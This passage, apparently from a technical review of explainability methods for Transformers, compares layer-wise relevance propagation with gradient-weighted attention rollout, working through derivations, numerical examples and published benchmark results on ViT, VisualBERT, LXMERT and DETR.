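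Such differences between heads are expected because each row of an attention map adds up to 1, even in a head whose output later layers don't use. LRP would give that head little relevance. But its gradients would usually be small too, so gradient-weighted attention already includes one measure of how much a head matters. Transformer attribution adds relevance as a second measure, which provides less new information the more closely relevance and gradients agree.

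Relevance may also have a different pattern from attention within a single head. For the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$, the LRP rule for the product $O = AV$, with the halving that restores conservation, gives

$$R^A_{ij} = A_{ij} \sum_p V_{jp}\,\frac{R_{ip}}{2\,O_{ip}},$$

where $p$ runs over the elements of the head's output for token $i$ and $R_{ip}$ is the relevance that arrives at each of them. This is also the rule that Achtibat and colleagues use, apart from a small constant in the denominator. The sum depends on the value vector of token $j$, so a token with a large attention weight and a value vector near zero gets hardly any relevance. That sounds like a strong reason to prefer $R^A$ to the bare attention weight.

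But the gradient also contains the value vector. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla A_{ij} = \sum_p V_{jp}\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial O_{ip}},$$

and if the value vector is zero, the gradient is zero too. Gradient-weighted attention therefore does not share the weakness of raw attention, which ignores the values entirely. The two sums have the same form and differ only in how they weight the elements of the value vector: one uses relevance divided by output, the other the gradient of the class score. A good part of what LRP adds to the attention map is already there once one multiplies by the gradient.

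### Several layers and the size of the scores

With more than one layer, the ranking can change even if $R^A = cA$ everywhere. Multiplying two layers gives

$$(I + c\bar A_2)(I + c\bar A_1) = I + c\,(\bar A_1 + \bar A_2) + c^2 \bar A_2 \bar A_1.$$

Information that reaches CLS in one attention step is multiplied by $c$, and information that needs two steps is multiplied by $c^2$. A small $c$ therefore gives short routes more weight relative to long ones.

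Suppose that in the layer 2 weighted map, CLS has a score of 0.1 for token *a* and 0.5 for a middle position, and that in layer 1 the middle position has a score of 0.5 for token *b*. All other entries are zero. With $c = 1$, *a* gets 0.1 and *b* gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With $c = 0.1$, *a* gets 0.01 and *b* gets 0.0025, which reverses their order. The two tokens tie at $c = 0.4$.

Relevance scores and attention weights differ in size. Transformer attribution, Chefer and colleagues' first method, starts with a relevance of 1 and normalizes the scores so that the total for any attention map, over all its heads, stays between 0 and 1. In a layer with 12 heads, the attention weights in the CLS rows add up to 12. If no relevance scores are negative, the scores in those rows add up to at most 1, so on average they are at most one-twelfth as large as the attention weights. Transformer attribution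 would then give less weight to long routes than gradient-weighted attention does.

A single score can still be far larger than the total. The LRP rules of Chefer and colleagues pass relevance through the softmax unchanged. When Achtibat and colleagues did the same in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using their own rules for every other layer, the relevance values ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, compared with −4 to 4 under their own softmax rule. With values that large, the identity matrix would be negligible and the longest routes would dominate. Such extremes were presumably rare in the ViT and BERT models on which Transformer attribution did well, but we clearly cannot assume that the values in $R^A$ will stay small in every model.

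Gradient-weighted attention has a milder form of the problem. Doubling all of a network's class scores leaves the predicted class unchanged for every input, but it doubles every gradient and therefore every $\bar A$. The identity matrix does not change, so the long routes gain weight and the ranking of the tokens can change. The same is true of Transformer attribution, because it multiplies by the same gradients.

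The identity matrix matters because it keeps the old table in each update. When Chefer and colleagues removed that table, leaving only the new term, average precision in a segmentation test on an object detector fell from 13.1 to 0.1. Without the old table, information counts only if it passes through attention in every layer.

### What if the relevance is itself a gradient?

The simplest way to compute a relevance score for an attention weight is Gradient × Input, with the weight as the input. It gives

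$$R^A = A \odot \nabla A.$$

Putting this into the formula of Transformer attribution, a step that neither paper by Chefer and colleagues takes, leads to

$$\nabla A \odot R^A = A \odot (\nabla A)^2.$$

Attention weights and squares are never negative, so the clamp removes nothing. An entry where more attention would lower the class score now counts in favour of the class, and the larger that drop would be, the higher the entry's score.

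In the example with two heads, this version gives *a* (0.008 + 0.108)/2 = 0.058 and *b* (0.050 + 0.112)/2 = 0.081. The largest single product, 0.112, belongs to *b* in head 2, where the gradient is −0.4. Here are the scores of the two tokens under each way of merging the heads:

| Merging of the heads | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention, as in rollout | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times attention, without the clamp | 0.13 | −0.09 |
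| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Transformer attribution, with the relevance assumed above | 0.02 | 0.075 |
| Transformer attribution, with Gradient × Input as the relevance | 0.058 | 0.081 |

Without the clamp, *b* is, on balance, evidence against the class. The clamp hides this by keeping the +0.10 from head 1 and discarding the −0.28 from head 2. Achtibat and colleagues criticize gradient-weighted attention for this, since it can only attribute positively and leaves out counteracting evidence. Squaring the gradient turns that evidence into support instead of discarding it.

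Squaring the gradient can also make the explanation the same for two opposite labels. If a film-review classifier's score for "negative" is always minus its score for "positive", switching labels reverses the sign of every gradient but leaves $A \odot (\nabla A)^2$ unchanged. Gradient-weighted attention does distinguish the labels. In the example, it gives (0.13, 0.05) for the original label and (0, 0.14) for the opposite one, because only the entry for *b* in head 2 has a positive gradient after the switch.

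Even where no gradient is negative, the square exaggerates differences. Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and one-number values of 6 and 2. If the gradient with respect to the head's output is 1, the gradients of the two weights are 6 and 2. Gradient-weighted attention then gives the tokens scores of 3 and 1, in proportion to their contributions to the output. Transformer attribution with $R^A = A \odot \nabla A$ gives them 18 and 2. The order is the same here, but after averaging over heads, the exaggeration can determine which token ranks first, because a head with a few large gradients outweighs several heads with moderate ones.

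The derivation helps to make sense of a remark by Achtibat and colleagues. They write that Transformer attribution yields "an approximation of the mean squared relevance value" and so departs from what relevance means in LRP. If $R^A = A \odot \nabla A$, then the gradient is $R^A$ divided by $A$, and the product is

$$\nabla A \odot R^A = \frac{(R^A)^2}{A}$$

for every entry with a positive attention weight. The average over heads is therefore a mean of squared relevance scores, each divided by its attention weight. The division means that it is not exactly the mean square, and of two entries with equal relevance, the one with less attention scores higher. But the objection stands in this case, since squared scores do not add up to the output and cannot be negative.

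### Why the actual relevance scores differ

Chefer and colleagues compute $R^A$ in Transformer attribution by passing relevance back through the layers, not by Gradient × Input. In layers with fixed weights, they pass it only through positive contributions, whereas a gradient includes both positive and negative ones. An entry can therefore appear to help the class under one method but not the other.

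Suppose a neuron with an activation of 1 feeds two others, $k_1$ and $k_2$, whose values the network adds to get the class score. The first neuron contributes 1 to $k_1$, which has no other input, and −3 to $k_2$, which also receives 5 from another neuron. So $k_1$ is 1, $k_2$ is 2, and the class score is 3. Raising the first neuron's activation slightly raises $k_1$ by the same amount and lowers $k_2$ by three times as much, so its gradient is −2. Under the positive-only rule, an initial relevance of 1 splits into 1/3 for $k_1$ and 2/3 for $k_2$. The first neuron receives the whole 1/3 from $k_1$ and nothing from $k_2$, so it has positive relevance and a negative gradient.

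If an attention weight is in the same position, the product of its relevance and gradient is negative, and the clamp removes it. This happened to *b* in head 2 of the earlier example, where the relevance was 0.55 and the gradient was −0.4. The clamp therefore affects the result in the actual method, and the gradient can correct a relevance score that ignored the opposing evidence. The method also departs from Gradient × Input in how it normalizes at skip connections and treats the softmax.

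The film reviews give some evidence that the difference is large enough to matter. Chefer and colleagues explained both labels for the same review and found that Transformer attribution highlighted separate support for each. If $R^A$ had been close to $A \odot \nabla A$, a classifier with two nearly opposite scores should have produced nearly the same highlighting for both labels. However, they showed only a handful of reviews, and neither paper reports how closely $R^A$ follows $A$ or $A \odot \nabla A$ in a trained network. The rankings may differ, but we can't tell how often from the formulas alone.

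### The extra rules for co-attention

Chefer and colleagues needed rules for co-attention models that their first paper did not contain. LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures, processes the words and the image regions as two sequences and lets each attend to the other. This requires four tables instead of a single table $R$. $R^{tt}$ records the influence of text tokens on text tokens, $R^{ii}$ of image tokens on image tokens, $R^{ti}$ of image tokens on text tokens, and $R^{it}$ of text tokens on image tokens. The first two start as identity matrices and the other two as zeros, since neither sequence has any information from the other before the first co-attention layer.

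Let $s$ be the sequence that a layer updates and $q$ the other one. A self-attention layer applies the familiar update to $R^{ss}$. It also mixes whatever the tokens of $s$ have already taken from $q$, so it needs a second update of the same form:

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar A R^{sq}.$$

In a co-attention layer, where $s$ attends to $q$, the updates are

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar R^{ss})^\top \bar A\, \bar R^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A R^{qs}.$$

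The factor $\bar R^{qq}$ accounts for earlier mixing among the tokens of $q$, since attention to one image region may bring in information from another. The factor on the left accounts for mixing among the tokens of $s$, so a text token's row also includes the co-attention of other text tokens, in proportion to how much information they had already taken from it. The second update covers information that passes from the text to the image and back. If image regions already contain information from the question, words that attend to those regions get some of it back.

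The bars on $\bar R^{ss}$ and $\bar R^{qq}$ mean that the rows are normalized. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix from the table, divide each row of the remainder by its sum, and add the identity matrix back. They do this because multiplying by gradients usually makes the entries of $\bar A$ small, so a token's own share of 1 would otherwise be far larger than the total contribution from its neighbours. After the normalization, the token and its context each have a total weight of 1.

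An invented example with two image regions shows the effect. Region 1 has the row (1.02, 0.08) in $R^{ii}$, and region 2 has (0.01, 1.09). Subtracting the identity matrix leaves (0.02, 0.08) and (0.01, 0.09), which the normalization scales up to (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9). Adding the identity matrix back gives (1.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 1.9). CLS is the only text token in this example, and its weighted co-attention is 0.3 to region 1 and 0.1 to region 2. The left factor multiplies both scores by the same number, so it can be ignored.

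| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-attention alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| With $R^{ii}$ before normalization | 0.307 | 0.133 |
| With $\bar R^{ii}$ after normalization | 0.37 | 0.43 |

CLS attends mostly to region 1, but most of the image information in region 1 came from region 2. Only the normalized version gives region 2's contribution enough weight to rank it first.

Normalizing the rows is a choice about how much context should count, independent of LRP. It also makes replacing $R^A$ with $A$ matter less in one respect. The division cancels any common factor that shrinks all the context entries in a row, so the overall size of the relevance scores matters less here than in a pure self-attention model, where Chefer and colleagues do not normalize.

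The same rules cover models with a separate encoder and decoder. The object detector DETR encodes the image with self-attention, and its decoder has a set of query tokens that each represent one possible object. The decoder attends to the encoded image, but the encoder does not attend to the decoder, so the second co-attention update does not apply. Row $j$ of the decoder-to-encoder table shows which parts of the image led to detection $j$.

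Chefer and colleagues tested the normalization by removing it. Average precision in the DETR segmentation test fell from 13.1 to 11.7, while the perturbation results for LXMERT hardly changed. They attributed the small effect on LXMERT to its input, which has only 36 image regions after a filter removes overlapping ones. The most relevant region is usually the same with or without the extra context, and it is often enough for the model to answer the question.

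For some models and scores, the new method differs from Transformer attribution only in using the attention weights $A$ in place of the relevance scores $R^A$. This is true for all tokens in VisualBERT, which joins the words and image regions into one sequence and uses only self-attention. It is nearly true for the word scores in LXMERT. CLS belongs to the text in that model, so the word scores come from the CLS row of $R^{tt}$, where the ordinary self-attention update dominates. The image-region scores come from $R^{ti}$, for which Transformer attribution had no rule. To include it as a baseline, Chefer and colleagues used only LXMERT's last co-attention map, with the heads weighted by gradient and relevance. On the image scores, the two methods therefore differ in both the LRP weighting and the co-attention rules. Putting $R^A$ into the new rules in place of $A$ separates these two differences,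 and Chefer and colleagues ran that version on LXMERT too.

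## Did perturbation scores fall when relevance propagation was removed?

Removing relevance propagation did not worsen perturbation scores in most tests. Chefer and colleagues ran twelve perturbation tests comparing two versions that differ only in head weighting. One uses the attention relevance from LRP, and the other uses the plain attention weights. Without LRP, the score was better in eight tests, worse in three and the same in one. The largest loss was 0.68 points and the largest gain was 3.11.

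| Model and test | Negative AUC with LRP (high is good) | Negative AUC without LRP | Positive AUC with LRP (low is good) | Positive AUC without LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, predicted class | 54.16 | 54.61 | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| ViT, true class | 55.04 | 55.67 | 16.04 | 16.72 |
| VisualBERT, image regions | 68.19 | 68.40 | 49.39 | 49.90 |
| VisualBERT, words | 49.68 | 52.79 | 33.91 | 31.66 |
| LXMERT, image regions | 62.41 | 63.24 | 51.10 | 51.10 |
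| LXMERT, words | 48.25 | 48.70 | 21.68 | 21.61 |

For ViT and VisualBERT, which contain only self-attention, the table compares Transformer attribution with gradient-weighted attention. For LXMERT, it compares two versions of the new co-attention rules, one with $R^A$ and one with $A$. The table leaves out the object detector DETR because Chefer and colleagues did not report a DETR test in which only LRP changes.

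### ViT and the missing combination

For ViT, Chefer and colleagues repeated the test from their first paper with the same model and the same ImageNet photographs. When they explained the predicted class, dropping LRP improved negative perturbation by 0.45 points and worsened positive perturbation by 0.29. For the true class, it improved negative perturbation by 0.63 points and worsened positive perturbation by 0.68.

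The changes on the two tests nearly cancel out. For the predicted class, the difference between the two AUCs, a rough measure of how far a ranking is from chance, is 37.13 with LRP and 37.29 without it. For the true class, the difference is 39.00 with LRP and 38.95 without it. For rollout, it is 33.05. On ViT, LRP seems to make performance slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other.

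The new result also supplies the combination that the ablation in the first paper left out, a method with the gradient but without LRP:

| | Without LRP | With LRP |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the gradient** | 53.10 negative, 20.05 positive | 52.88 negative, 18.23 positive |
| **With the gradient** | 54.61 negative, 17.32 positive | 54.16 negative, 17.03 positive |

LRP improves the positive perturbation result by 1.82 points without the gradient, but by only 0.29 points with it. LRP makes the negative perturbation result slightly worse in both cases.

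Removing the gradient worsens the scores more than removing LRP. Taking the gradient out of gradient-weighted attention, which leaves rollout, worsens them by 1.51 points in negative perturbation and 2.73 in positive. Taking it out of Transformer attribution worsens them by 1.28 and 1.20. So the gradient still helps a method that already has LRP, while LRP hardly helps a method that already has the gradient. We had some reason to expect this from the formulas, since the gradient of an attention weight already contains the value vector that relevance would bring in.

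The version with LRP and no gradient doesn't quite fit the two-by-two comparison, because Chefer and colleagues multiplied the relevance by the attention map instead of using the relevance alone. Relevance alone might have scored somewhat differently, but this doesn't affect the bottom row, which is the comparison that matters for dropping LRP.

The ViT results also help show where the class-specific information comes from, which the first paper left open. When Chefer and colleagues explained the true class instead of the predicted one, gradient-weighted attention improved by 1.06 points in negative perturbation and 0.60 in positive perturbation. Transformer attribution improved by 0.88 and 0.99. Gradient-weighted attention therefore benefits from knowing the right class even without LRP, which supports the view that the class-specific information comes from the gradient.

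Gradients can work well without LRP. Gradient-weighted attention has a positive AUC of 17.32 without it, so Grad-CAM's poor score of 34.06 must have another cause.

### VisualBERT, where dropping LRP helped most

VisualBERT and LXMERT answer questions about photographs, such as "Is the tub white?" Chefer and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from the validation set of VQA, a standard collection of such questions. They removed either image regions or question words, leaving the other input intact, and measured how often the model's top answer was still correct.

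For image regions in VisualBERT, the result resembles the one for ViT. Dropping LRP improved negative perturbation by 0.21 points and worsened positive perturbation by 0.51. For words, dropping LRP improved both, by 3.11 and 2.25 points respectively, the largest differences in all twelve tests. Chefer and colleagues concluded from VisualBERT that LRP is unnecessary. This conclusion requires only that dropping LRP causes no clear loss, but for words, the relevance scores made the ranking worse.

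Because the questions are short, a few changed rankings could produce a difference of this size. In the earlier example of a four-token film review, moving the decisive word from first to second place raised the positive AUC by 25 points. If every question behaved like that review, a mean difference of 2.25 points would result from the decisive word slipping one place in about one question in eleven. This is only a rough estimate, because real questions vary in length and the model can sometimes guess the answer from the picture alone.

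Chefer and colleagues do not explain why the words in VisualBERT differ from the other cases. The formulas allow two explanations. LRP may give too much relevance to a head or to a word within a head, or the relevance scores may be smaller than attention weights, which reduces the influence of information that passes through several layers. Scaling up the relevance scores to match the attention weights in size could distinguish between these explanations. If the word results then improved to the level of gradient-weighted attention, the problem would be the size of the relevance scores, not their pattern. The paper and its supplement contain no such test.

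### LXMERT, with the new rules held fixed

On LXMERT's image regions, the two published methods differ in their co-attention rules as well as in LRP, so comparing them can't tell us which change caused a difference in the scores. The supplement by Chefer and colleagues contains the test that separates the two, a version of the new method with LRP put back in:

| Test on LXMERT | Transformer attribution | New rules, with LRP | New rules, without LRP |
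|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions, negative AUC | 61.46 | 62.41 | 63.24 |
| Image regions, positive AUC | 52.75 | 51.10 | 51.10 |
| Words, negative AUC | 48.24 | 48.25 | 48.70 |
| Words, positive AUC | 21.68 | 21.68 | 21.61 |

The first column of scores uses the old rules with LRP, the second uses the new rules with LRP, and the third uses the new rules without LRP. For image regions, the new rules account for the whole 1.65-point gain in positive perturbation and for 0.95 of the 1.78 points gained in negative perturbation. Dropping LRP accounts for the other 0.83 points. The new rules therefore account for about three quarters of the combined gain on the two tests.

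For words, where self-attention dominates the scores, the new rules make almost no difference. Dropping LRP also makes little difference, with gains of 0.45 and 0.07 points.

The word tests on LXMERT separate good methods from bad ones well. In negative perturbation, rollout scored 32.05, raw attention 38.32 and partial LRP 45.15, while the new method scored 48.25 with LRP and 48.70 without it. That near-tie is better evidence that LRP adds nothing than a near-tie in the negative test on image regions would be, because the image test separates the methods much less. Rollout was the worst there with 58.64, and even raw attention reached 61.34, within two points of the best result.

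Other small changes to the new method affected the image scores by similar amounts. When Chefer and colleagues removed the normalization of the self-attention tables, the negative AUC for image regions fell by 0.75 points, to 62.49, while the positive AUC improved by 0.50, to 50.60. They called this effect relatively mild, and by that standard the effect of LRP on LXMERT is mild too. They recommend eliminating LRP because it takes work to implement and did not improve the scores. They do not claim that it does serious harm.

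### Why the DETR result is no evidence about LRP

The largest improvement in the paper has little to do with LRP. Chefer and colleagues computed an attribution for each object that DETR detected, turned it into a mask and compared the mask with the object outlines in 5,000 images from the MSCOCO dataset. They used only detections with a probability above 50% and set the cut-off for each mask with Otsu's method, which automatically divides the scores into high and low groups.

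| Method | Average precision, all objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Transformer attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |

Gradient-weighted attention scores 13.1, nearly double Transformer attribution's 7.2. Dropping LRP may not explain this improvement, because Transformer attribution was also at a disadvantage. As on LXMERT, Chefer and colleagues gave it only the last co-attention map, while the new method uses the co-attention maps of all the decoder layers and accounts for mixing within the encoder.

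The other baselines have the same limitation, whether or not they use LRP. Raw attention, Grad-CAM and partial LRP use only the last attention layer, and the version of rollout in this test also includes only the last co-attention map. None scored above 7.2. These scores are consistent with the missing co-attention rules limiting the older methods, but they don't prove it.

In an ablation, Chefer and colleagues added each co-attention map directly, without correcting for the mixing that self-attention had already done, and average precision fell from 13.1 to 11.5. That is still far ahead of Transformer attribution, at 7.2. The remaining gap combines the effect of using all the co-attention maps with the effect of dropping LRP, and no experiment on DETR separates them. Separating them would require repeating the LXMERT test on DETR, with relevance scores in the new rules.

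Chefer and colleagues took the DETR result as evidence that models with other kinds of attention need their new formulations, and did not attribute it to the absence of LRP. They do conclude that their method leads "by a very sizable margin" in most experiments, but that lead is over all methods, and the large margins over Transformer attribution are mainly in experiments with co-attention. On LXMERT, where we can check whether removing LRP caused the gain, most of the gain remained after they put LRP back in.

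Like the segmentation test on ViT, the DETR test only measures whether an attribution covers the object. Chefer and colleagues counted a mask as correct if its overlap with the true outline (intersection over union) was at least 0.2, rather than the usual 0.5. They also left out small objects. They explained that with a stricter threshold, the baselines did only slightly better than chance and their own method only two to three times better.

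### Which differences could be due to chance?

Chefer and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs for any of these tests. Repeating a test on the same model and pictures would not help much, since both methods compute the same scores every time. The uncertainty comes from which pictures and questions were sampled and which models they tested.

We can put an upper limit on the sampling error without the original data. The AUC for a single sample lies between 0 and 100%, so its standard deviation is at most 50 points. The standard error of the mean is therefore at most 0.5 points with 10,000 samples and 0.22 with the 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For the difference between two methods, the limits are 0.71 and 0.32 points if each method was tested on a separate set of samples. The error is probably smaller if both methods ranked tokens for the same pictures, which is the natural way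 to run the test, because a picture that is easy for one method is usually easy for the other.

The word results for VisualBERT, 3.11 and 2.25 points, are more than three times the limit, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The ViT differences for the true class, 0.63 and 0.68 points, are about twice the limit and are probably real. The difference of 0.07 points for words in LXMERT could easily be due to chance. Judging the other differences would require results for individual samples, but the paper contains only averages.

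Dropping LRP improved negative perturbation scores in all six cases, but it never improved positive perturbation scores for image tokens. Those scores got worse in both ViT tests and in VisualBERT, and didn't change in LXMERT. LRP may therefore be slightly better at finding the most important parts of an image and slightly worse at identifying the parts the model can do without. If so, dropping it would give slightly worse results for someone who only wants to find the few most important patches. On ViT, the positive score worsened by at most 0.68 points, about a sixth of the improvement that Transformer attribution made over rollout for the true class.

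The six cases are not independent, however. They come from only three trained networks. The two ViT cases use the same network and the same photographs, and VisualBERT and LXMERT do the same task on questions from the same dataset. With 50,000 photographs, the result for this particular ViT is quite precise, but testing more photographs would not show whether it holds for a different ViT.

### Tests by other researchers

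An independent check would run Transformer attribution and gradient-weighted attention on the same model, with the same inputs and the same way of removing tokens. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) comes close with a large comparison of attribution methods, but of these two it includes only gradient-weighted attention, under the name GenAtt. Its supplement describes both methods and repeats the 2021 claim that the version without LRP is at least as effective, but it cites Chefer and colleagues for this, so it is not a second confirmation.

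The comparison is still useful because it covers other Vision Transformers. Mehri and colleagues used a ViT-Base with smaller patches of 8 × 8 pixels, a larger model called EVA Large, and a ViT trained to recognize abnormal bone X-rays. They tested the first two on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the third on 2,000 X-rays. They deleted patches from the input instead of painting them black, since a black patch may still carry information or create a pattern the model has never seen.

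Gradient-weighted attention had been the strongest method for such models, but on EVA Large it fell behind baselines such as the original, channel-based Grad-CAM. DecompX gave the best overall results. It splits each token's vector into the parts contributed by the different input tokens and carries these parts forward through the network. Mehri and colleagues improved DecompX by starting it separately from each layer in the second half of the network and adding up the results.

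Gradient-weighted attention performed well on one ViT but not on every other ViT. We don't know whether LRP would have helped on EVA Large, because Mehri and colleagues did not run Transformer attribution there. Transformer attribution's scores might have dropped just as much, since it shares the gradient, the clamp and the rollout with gradient-weighted attention. But the 2021 result on ViT-Base does not rule out a larger difference between the two methods on a model that is harder for both to explain.

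Mehri and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the size of the relevance scores. Small scores give long routes little weight, which brings the product over the layers close to a simple sum of the weighted maps. When they added the layers of gradient-weighted attention instead of multiplying them, the results neither improved nor got worse. The weight of the long routes made little difference, at least on their Vision Transformers. This may be part of the reason why smaller relevance scores had so little effect on the ViT results of 2021. It leaves open whether size matters more for words in VisualBERT.

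Other studies include the version with LRP. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024), for example, uses Transformer attribution as a baseline for Vision Transformers. However, comparing a score with LRP from one study to a score without it from another would not reliably show the effect of removing LRP. The clean differences on ViT are all below 0.7 points, and a different checkpoint, set of photographs or way of masking patches could easily change the scores by more than that.

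### Keeping LRP for selected heads

Unlike Chefer and colleagues, *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) kept LRP, but it let relevance pass only through heads with a recognizable role, on the theory that the other heads add noise.

The method selects two kinds of head. A positional head puts its largest attention weight on the same relative position, such as the next word, more than 80% of the time. A syntactic head points between words in one of four grammatical relations, such as verb and subject, clearly more often than a head that always pointed to the most common position for that relation. During the LRP pass, the method sets the relevance of all other heads to zero and rescales the rest to restore the total. The remaining steps are the same as in Transformer attribution.

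The tests used BERT on five text datasets. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain reviews, MNLI contains pairs of sentences labeled with their logical relation, and QQP contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates. The scores are the average drop in the model's confidence after masking the highest-ranked tokens, so a higher score is better. As a control, one version kept the same number of heads but chose them at random.

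| Dataset | Gradient-weighted attention | LRP with random heads | LRP with selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.423 | 0.432 | 0.438 |
| IMDB | 0.384 | 0.387 | 0.392 |
| Yelp | 0.404 | 0.426 | 0.434 |
| MNLI | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.148 |
| QQP | 0.447 | 0.448 | 0.451 |

LRP with selected heads beat gradient-weighted attention on every dataset, by 0.004 to 0.030. The abstract also reports a 33% improvement, but on a question-answering test that did not include gradient-weighted attention as a baseline.

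These results do not show on their own that LRP is worth keeping, because the two methods differ in both the use of LRP and the number of heads. The baselines also do not include Transformer attribution, which would show what LRP does with all heads. The control with random heads already achieves 0.009 of the 0.015 gain on SST-2 and 0.022 of the 0.030 gain on Yelp, which makes the result harder to interpret. The paper's explanation is that even a random selection reduces irrelevant information, but a random selection removes useful heads as readily as useless ones, so it is not clear why it should help. Selecting the heads by role then adds only 0.003 to 0.008, and the results for different random selections on SST-2 have a standard deviation of 0.005.

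A further experiment on SST-2 may be closer to a clean comparison than the paper recognizes. The researchers gradually switched the excluded heads back on, from 10% to all of them. Performance declined as more heads returned and ended at the level of gradient-weighted attention. The paper states that the method becomes gradient-weighted attention once every head is on, but this contradicts its own formula, in which the method still multiplies the gradient by relevance scores from LRP. That makes it essentially Transformer attribution.

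If the researchers ran their formula as written, they unintentionally compared Transformer attribution with gradient-weighted attention on BERT and found that the two performed about the same. The advantage of their method would then come from leaving out heads, not from LRP. If they instead used the known score of gradient-weighted attention as the end point of the curve, the experiment provides no such evidence. It would be easy to test this directly by averaging gradient-weighted attention over only the selected heads and checking whether the advantage of LRP disappears.

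## Is relevance propagation a different thing from a gradient?

LRP and gradients give the same numbers in most parts of a Transformer, and the current forms of LRP amount to a gradient with a few corrections. The dispute is about whether those corrections are right.

### Gradient × Input as an LRP rule

Take a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$. Gradient × Input gives a score to each of them, $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ and $R(y_j) = y_j\,\partial f/\partial y_j$, and the chain rule connects the two gradients. Ali and colleagues put the scores into the chain rule and get

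$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Like LRP, this rule passes relevance from a layer's outputs to its inputs. If the layer has fixed weights, the derivative is the weight, and the formula becomes the basic LRP rule of Bach and colleagues. In the first section's example, a neuron had a relevance of 10 to pass on, and its inputs contributed 6 and −2. Both methods give those inputs relevances of 15 and −5.

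In Transformer attribution, Chefer and colleagues' LRP also starts from Gradient × Input at multiplications and additions, and then normalizes the result.

The formula also shows which layers conserve relevance. The sum of the input scores measures how fast the output grows when every input grows by the same proportion. If doubling the inputs doubles the output, the total relevance stays the same. If doubling them quadruples the output, as in a product of two inputs, the relevance doubles, which is the problem Chefer and colleagues found when they multiplied $A$ by $V$. If doubling the inputs leaves the output unchanged, as it does for one kind of layer found in every Transformer block, the relevance vanishes.

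### How LayerNorm loses relevance

LayerNorm keeps a token's vector at a standard size. It subtracts the mean of the elements and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow, but they are linear and cause no trouble here. Ali and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input changes the total relevance by a fixed factor:

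$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the factor is about one millionth, so the loss is about 99.9999%. Achtibat and colleagues give 99% for the same values.

Suppose a token's vector is (3, 3, 1, 1). Its mean is 2 and its variance is 1, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose also that the gradients of the class score with respect to these four outputs are 4, 1, 1 and 0.

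| | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Element 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |
| Relevance that arrives at the output | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient × Input | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The same, with the standard deviation held constant | 7.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 4 |

(The zero is actually 0.000004 because of $\varepsilon$.) The individual scores under Gradient × Input are not small, but they must cancel because doubling the whole vector would also double the standard deviation and leave the output unchanged.

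A token's score is the sum of the relevance scores across its vector, and LayerNorm treats each token separately, so the loss of relevance affects every token's score as well as the total. In models such as BERT, LayerNorm comes after the skip connection, so all relevance passes through it. At the input of each LayerNorm, plain Gradient × Input gives every token a score near zero, however much the token contributed.

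### The covariance term in attention heads

An attention head depends on a token in two ways. The token supplies a value that the head averages, and it also influences the weights of that average, because its key enters the softmax. A gradient includes both effects. For a head whose row $i$ averages the vectors $x_j$ with weights $A_{ij}$, which come from matching scores $s_{ij}$, Ali and colleagues show that

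$$\text{relevance of all inputs} = \text{relevance of the outputs} + 2\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(s_i, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial O_i}.$$

The covariance in row $i$ uses that row's attention weights as probabilities. It is large if the tokens with high matching scores also have unusual vectors. Some covariance is likely, because the matching scores are computed from the same vectors. Ali and colleagues assume for simplicity that scores and vectors average to zero. The equation holds without this assumption, because both extra terms in their general derivation are covariances by definition.

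An attention head whose vectors are single numbers can show this. Token *c*, with the number 0.693, attends to token *a*, with the number 3, and token *b*, with the number 1. Multiplying *c*'s number by each of theirs gives matching scores of 2.08 and 0.69, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output, which is also the class score in this example, is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

Token *b* supplied 0.2 of the 2.6, but Gradient × Input gives it −0.02. A small increase in *b*'s number would add to the output directly, but it would also shift attention from the larger *a* to *b*, which would lower the output by slightly more. Token *a* gets 3.07 and *c* gets 0.44. The three scores add up to 3.49, which exceeds the output by twice the covariance of 0.44. Ali and colleagues argue that in a layer with many heads, errors of this kind give some heads too much weight in the explanation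 and others too little.

### Two rules that hold things constant

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating part of each layer as a constant. In the attention head, they treat the attention weights as if they were the fixed weights of a linear layer, and then apply the basic LRP rule to the values:

$$R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{\sum_k A_{ik}V_{kp}}\,R(O_{ip}).$$

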